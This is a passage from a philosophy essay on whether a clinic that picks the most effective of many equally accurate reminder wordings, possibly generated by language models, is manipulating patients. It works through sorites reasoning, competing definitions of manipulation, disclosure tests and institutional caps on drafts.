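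Organisations raise another difficulty, because different people may hold the two aims. Suppose the reviewers care only about accuracy and the testers only about bookings. Nobody then ranks one aim above the other, so Kant's question about one person's motives has no obvious answer.

The defender's test still works if we apply it to the organisation's rules. If the testers can't overrule a reviewer who rejects their favourite draft, accuracy limits the pursuit of bookings even though no individual ranks one above the other. The division of labour can even make this limit easier to keep, because a reviewer who never sees the booking figures doesn't have to disregard a reason she knows about, which Raz's Colin must do.

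A veto over drafts isn't enough, though, if the testers can influence the reviewers in other ways. The testers might resubmit a rejected draft with small changes until a tired reviewer passes it, or have a say in who becomes a reviewer. Suppose the reviewers reject E for scoring 70, and the director, who has seen that it brings in 30 bookings per 100 patients, lowers the pass mark to 70. The reviewers can apply the new mark honestly, but the clinic has let bookings determine how accurate its messages must be.

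## Whether there is a principled cutoff

A clinic that never lowers its pass mark for accuracy to get more bookings can still select as strongly as it likes for effect among the drafts that pass. If a little of this selection is harmless and a great deal is manipulative, it seems there must be a point at which it becomes too much.

### From one draft to ten thousand

In a hypothetical pool of drafts, every draft scores 96 for accuracy and contains the same facts, so only the wording differs. The clinic first sends the only draft it has, then the more effective of two, then the most effective of three, and so on up to 10,000. Its staff could never write or test that many, but a language model could write them and a second model could predict which would work best, much as a reward model chose among 12 or 20 replies in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

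The table assumes that different wordings bring in 10 bookings per 100 patients on average, and that their results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12. (These figures are invented.)

| Drafts in the pool | Winner's bookings per 100 patients, on average | Chance that the newest draft wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 50% |
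| 3 | 11.7 | 33% |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 15.0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 0.01% |

Adding a second draft gains about one booking per 100 patients, while adding the 10,000th gains about one per two million. Most added drafts don't change what patients read, because the nth draft has a one in n chance of being chosen over the earlier ones. Over all 10,000 drafts, the clinic changes its message about nine times on average.

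It is therefore hard to believe that any single step turns legitimate persuasion into manipulation, which suggests the following argument:

1. It isn't manipulative to send the only accurate draft.
2. If it isn't manipulative to send the most effective of n equally accurate drafts, it isn't manipulative to send the most effective of n + 1.
3. So it isn't manipulative to send the most effective of 10,000.

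Philosophers call this a *sorites* argument, after the Greek word for heap, because similar reasoning seems to prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left. The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that choosing from 10,000 drafts is manipulative can argue that removing one draft never makes the difference, and conclude that choosing from two drafts, or sending the only draft, is also manipulative.

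### What follows if no step makes the difference

One possible conclusion is that there is no cutoff, because the number of drafts a message is chosen from doesn't matter. Choosing from 10,000 drafts would then be as innocent as choosing from two.

A stricter critic who said that the clinic went wrong as soon as it had two drafts, because selection for effect begins there, would also have to condemn a nurse who asks a colleague which of two equally accurate openings is more likely to bring patients in. Even a single draft usually involves some selection, because a writer who hopes for bookings has tried several phrasings in her head.

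Another possibility is a sharp boundary that nobody could ever find. Premise 2 would then be false for exactly one number, perhaps 341. Some philosophers take this view of vague words in general. It keeps the logic simple, but nothing in the way people use the word "manipulation" seems to single out 341.

Or the boundary might be blurred, with clear cases on both sides and unclear ones between. On one version of this view, premise 2 is very nearly true at every step, but the small shortfalls add up over 9,999 steps. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation would still be real, just as red differs from orange even though no exact shade divides them.

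The fact that selection for effect comes in degrees is not enough to establish these conclusions. In *"Free will" is vague*, the philosopher Santiago Amaya argues first that free will is a matter of degree, and then separately that no sharp boundary divides free decisions from unfree ones. The second argument is needed because something that comes in degrees can still have a sharp boundary. Temperature comes in degrees, for example, yet at a given pressure water boils at a definite temperature.

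The blurred view also requires a clear case of manipulation at the far end of the series, and there may not be one. If all 10,000 drafts are equally accurate and help patients see their reasons equally well, one could reasonably think the clinic has simply found a very good sentence. I suspect people troubled by the far end are imagining that something else has changed by then, perhaps that the winning draft works by frightening people, or that patients would be shocked to learn how the clinic chose it.

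### Definitions with and without a line

Klenk's definition doesn't depend on the size of the pool. He holds that an action "just is or isn't manipulative", although its wrongness can vary. A clinic that would drop any winning draft that failed to reveal reasons doesn't manipulate, even if it chose from 10,000 drafts, whereas a clinic that would keep such a draft manipulates even if it chose from two. But concern for reasons also comes in degrees. One clinic would give up a single booking per 100 patients to avoid a draft that reveals no reasons, another would give up two, and another ten. Klenk would have to say how much concern is enough, and that could start a new series of cases that differ only slightly in degree of concern.

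In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence someone manipulative "to the extent that" it fails to "sufficiently engage" their ability to reflect and deliberate. This definition allows for degrees of manipulation, but the word "sufficiently" also implies a threshold, which Sunstein deliberately leaves open. He considers subliminal advertising clearly manipulative and a deer-crossing sign clearly not. One of his borderline cases, a website redesigned to draw customers to the most expensive products, is quite close to what the clinic does.

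Sunstein's newer definition, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), drops both phrases and describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". A message can respect that capacity to different degrees, so the definition still leaves open how much respect is enough, although it reads more like a yes-or-no test. Klenk objects to the earlier version because many influences that make no attempt to engage deliberation aren't manipulative. Under either version, the size of the pool matters only if it affects whether the selected message leaves patients room to think.

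According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Felicia Ackerman thinks "manipulation" has *combinatorial vagueness*. The word is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but no feature on her list is necessary or sufficient. It is unclear which combinations of features count as manipulation, rather than how much of one feature is too much.

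The philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio reaches a related view in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, after audiences rejected his definition of manipulation in several incompatible ways. He thinks English leaves open a cloud of admissible definitions, which agree on ordinary cases but disagree on unusual ones, such as manipulation that nobody intended. Automated selection may produce such cases. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a post in Klenk's series on a Cardiff University blog, describes software that tests versions of a web page on visitors and automatically adopts the winner. A designer who wanted only a good page may end up with one that exploits its users. If manipulation requires intention, this may not be manipulation, however many versions the software tried.

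In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the philosopher Shlomo Cohen expects some vagueness in any account of a social phenomenon. A later chapter of the same book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy* (2025), lists ten criteria for manipulation, none of them necessary. The more of them an act meets, the closer it comes to a typical case. They include the intensity of the intention to influence, a lack of transparency, and influence where people don't expect much of it. Patients expect a clinic to choose its words with some care, but not to try 10,000 versions. Cohen's account can therefore explain why a larger pool of candidate messages seems worse without setting a maximum size.

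Klenk argues in a post that theories consisting of a list of features don't explain what the features have in common, and that they can give conflicting advice, for instance when being transparent would make it harder to prevent harm. Cohen has an answer to the first objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating someone like a mechanism. Trying thousands of wordings to see which produces the most bookings fits that description rather well. The second objection is harder to answer, because a clinic told only that it has moved further from innocent influence doesn't know which feature to change.

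Other philosophers doubt that the definition matters so much. Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Anne Barnhill suggests finding the specific feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulative, and then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem.

Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation isn't even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. If he is right, even an exact boundary wouldn't tell the clinic what it may do, which is a further reason not to rely on the label. His view remains disputed. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an exchange for September 2026 between Cohen and Robert Noggle, who defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

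Barnhill's advice suggests looking for something other than the number of drafts that changes as a sender selects harder. There are three plausible candidates.

### When effect begins to cost accuracy

If every draft scores 96 for accuracy and contains the same facts, patients lose no accuracy when the clinic picks the one that gets the most bookings. But if the clinic prefers a draft that scores 95, or one that doesn't mention false alarms, because more people book after reading it, patients lose accuracy or information. The clinic had already done this when it sent D instead of A.

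A real clinic may choose the less accurate of two drafts without noticing. Both can receive a 96 while differing in accuracy by less than a mark, and the less accurate one may bring in more bookings.

Losing some accuracy is sometimes acceptable, as when a rounded figure helps more patients understand how good a test is. It is objectionable when it removes something patients would reasonably want to know before deciding.

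Manipulation can also occur when everything said is accurate. Klenk borrows an example from Barnhill in which Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. He may well be telling the truth. If he had picked that line from a thousand equally true ones because it made her feel guiltiest, Janice could still object, but not on the grounds that he left out information.

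### When the sender would keep a misleading draft

Suppose the clinic surveys patients after sending its winning draft and finds that a third of them think screening is compulsory. It could withdraw the reminder, or it could keep it because bookings are excellent. These responses seem to differ in kind, and the same difference separates Gorin's honest persuader from a manipulator. It doesn't depend on whether the clinic chose from two drafts or 10,000.

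However, a clinic with thousands of drafts can't use lost bookings as an excuse for sending a misleading one, as long as the runner-up doesn't mislead people in the same way. With the figures used earlier, replacing the winner with the runner-up loses about 2.3 bookings per 100 patients when there are two drafts, but only about 0.5 when there are 10,000, because the best drafts are so close in effect.

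If software picks the winning draft and nobody surveys the readers, nobody will find out if the draft misleads them. We then have to ask whether the procedure would detect and remove a misleading draft. A clinic that never checks what readers believe deserves little credit for being willing to drop a draft that misled them.

This test has blurred edges too. Almost any message misleads somebody, and a clinic might reasonably keep one that confuses one reader in 300.

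Keeping a misleading message in place isn't always manipulative either. A health authority might warn people that one batch of a medicine is contaminated and then learn that some readers think every batch is affected. If writing and checking a correction takes a day, the authority may leave the warning up until then so that nobody takes the contaminated tablets. Few people would call that manipulative if the authority then issues the correction.

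A sender can also pass the test and still manipulate. In a case that Klenk takes from Gorin, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, so Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes how pleasant it is to be drunk, without hiding what he wants. Adams could sincerely promise to take back anything that misled her, but that would not make his conduct any better.

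### When disclosure would spoil the effect

Under a disclosure test, selection for effect has gone too far if the extra effect depends on people not knowing about the selection. The clinic could check this by adding a note to its reminder saying "We tried 10,000 wordings and chose this one because it gets the most people to book." If bookings then fell to the level of an ordinary draft, the reminder would fail the test.

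The test fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates especially with Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. It also fits Sunstein's remark that victims of manipulation often feel justifiably betrayed afterwards. Patients who read the note can object before they book. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) likewise suggests that a nudge is less likely to face a convincing ethical objection when its aims are legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny.

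This test is fairly easy to run, unlike a test of motives. The clinic could send the note to half its patients and compare bookings. If the winner brings in 17.7 bookings per 100 patients without the note and 17 with it, secrecy contributes little. If bookings fall to 10 with the note, secrecy accounts for the winner's whole advantage over an average draft. If they fall to 14, the answer is again unclear.

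The note might put people off for innocent reasons, though. It makes the reminder longer, and some patients may dislike being part of a trial. A fairer comparison would give the other half an equally long note saying that the clinic had tested its wordings and chosen the clearest.

A more serious problem is that some innocent influence would fail the test. Cohen gives the example of dressing smartly for a job interview, which is meant to impress the interviewer without giving her an argument. Telling her "I tried on six outfits and chose the one that would impress you most" might well spoil the effect, but most people would say the candidate had dressed appropriately.

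And some manipulation would pass. Adams hid nothing from Wilson. In another of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, so a note explaining the selection would tell her nothing new. She still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

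Klenk objects more generally that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes the verdict depend on how the target responds, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. A disclosure test has the same defect, because a clinic that used the same procedure in two towns could pass where patients are trusting and fail where they are suspicious. He also worries that policymakers who accept the hidden-influence view will try to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. Disclosure is still a useful safeguard, since it lets patients judge how far to rely on the reminder.

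### How people judge a campaign

In *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (2024), a master's thesis that Klenk co-supervised, Dekker surveyed 100 people in the Netherlands about an invented campaign to change how they used energy. The campaign relied on social norms, as does the clinic's line about how many patients have already booked. Dekker varied whether the campaign came from the government or an energy supplier, and whether it gave reasons for its goal.

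People tended to find the campaign more manipulative if they thought it bypassed rational thought, or that its makers were indifferent to giving reasons. Their ratings of how covert or tricky it was did not significantly predict how manipulative they found it, although they often mentioned covertness and trickery when describing manipulation in their own words. The campaign's source made no difference to how manipulative they found it.

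This gives some support to Klenk's emphasis on indifference. However, leaving out the reasons made the campaigners seem more indifferent without making the campaign seem more manipulative, which counts against it. The link between the two ratings may therefore have another cause, such as a general dislike of the campaign. The study was also small and could easily have missed a modest effect. Dekker used a convenience sample of mostly well-educated people and asked only two questions about bypassing rationality.

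Dekker didn't ask how many wordings the campaigners had tried. To learn how people judge the gradual series, a researcher could tell different groups that the clinic had chosen from 1, 2, 100 or 10,000 drafts. A gradual rise in the number of people who object wouldn't show that their concept of manipulation was vague in the psychologist James Hampton's sense of picking out a category with no clearly defined boundary. If each of 100 people had a precise limit and those limits were spread evenly between 2 and 10,000 drafts, the share calling the clinic manipulative would rise smoothly even though each person was sure of their own limit.

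Asking each person about several pool sizes would help, although people who notice the pattern may adjust their answers to seem consistent. Klenk argues that surveys can correct for the narrow range of societies that most philosophers come from, but that it isn't clear how much they reveal if "manipulation" is a technical concept that takes expertise to apply.

### Why institutions may still need a line

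A health authority that runs fifty clinics can't just tell its staff to stop when selection for effect becomes excessive. Clinics would interpret the instruction differently, an inspector would have nothing definite to check, and each campaign could go slightly further than the last.

The authority might instead allow at most 12 drafts per campaign. With the earlier figures, the best of 12 brings in 13.3 bookings per 100 patients on average, so the clinics would get about 42 per cent of the possible gain from 10,000 drafts. They would also have far fewer drafts in which an error could slip past the doctor. But the authority couldn't show that 12 is better than 11 or 13.

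The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has objected that *threshold deontology*, the view that an act such as killing an innocent person is wrong unless enough lives are at stake, is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, its defenders must explain why killing one person is wrong when it saves 999 but not when it saves 1,000. The authority faces a similar question about the thirteenth draft.

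The charge is more damaging to a moral theory than to an institution's rule. A threshold deontologist claims that the morality of killing changes at some point, so she needs to explain why it changes there, or at least how it could change gradually. The authority makes no such claim about drafts. It can admit that a thirteenth draft would not have manipulated anybody, just as a legislature can set the voting age at 18 without believing that people suddenly mature on that birthday.

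The authority does have to justify having a limit and choosing it from a sensible range. A limit of one would prevent clinics from comparing two openings for clarity, while a limit of 5,000 would hardly restrain anyone. Within the sensible range, an arbitrary limit is better than letting each clinic set its own. It also does less harm if the consequences of slightly exceeding it are minor. A clinic that tests 13 drafts might have to explain itself, while one that tests 1,000 might lose control of its own campaigns. The US rule on mixed motives similarly softens its cutoff by separating liability from remedy.

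Even so, limiting the number of drafts is a poor rule because staff could get around it. They could run ten rounds of 12 drafts, each building on the previous round's winner, or discard weak drafts before anyone counts them. The authority would do better to regulate the changes patients have reason to care about. It could require every reminder to mention false alarms, make clinics withdraw any draft that misleads more than one reader in ten, and have them publish how they choose their messages. The one-in-ten limit is still partly arbitrary, but clinics can't get around it by changing how they count drafts.

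Legislators have reason to be more cautious, because their rules apply to everyone who tries to persuade others. Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) warns that a legal right not to be manipulated could be too vague or too broad, and suggests first banning the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Such a law would let the clinic send any draft that passed the accuracy check, so the clinic or its health authority would still have to decide how far to select drafts for effect.
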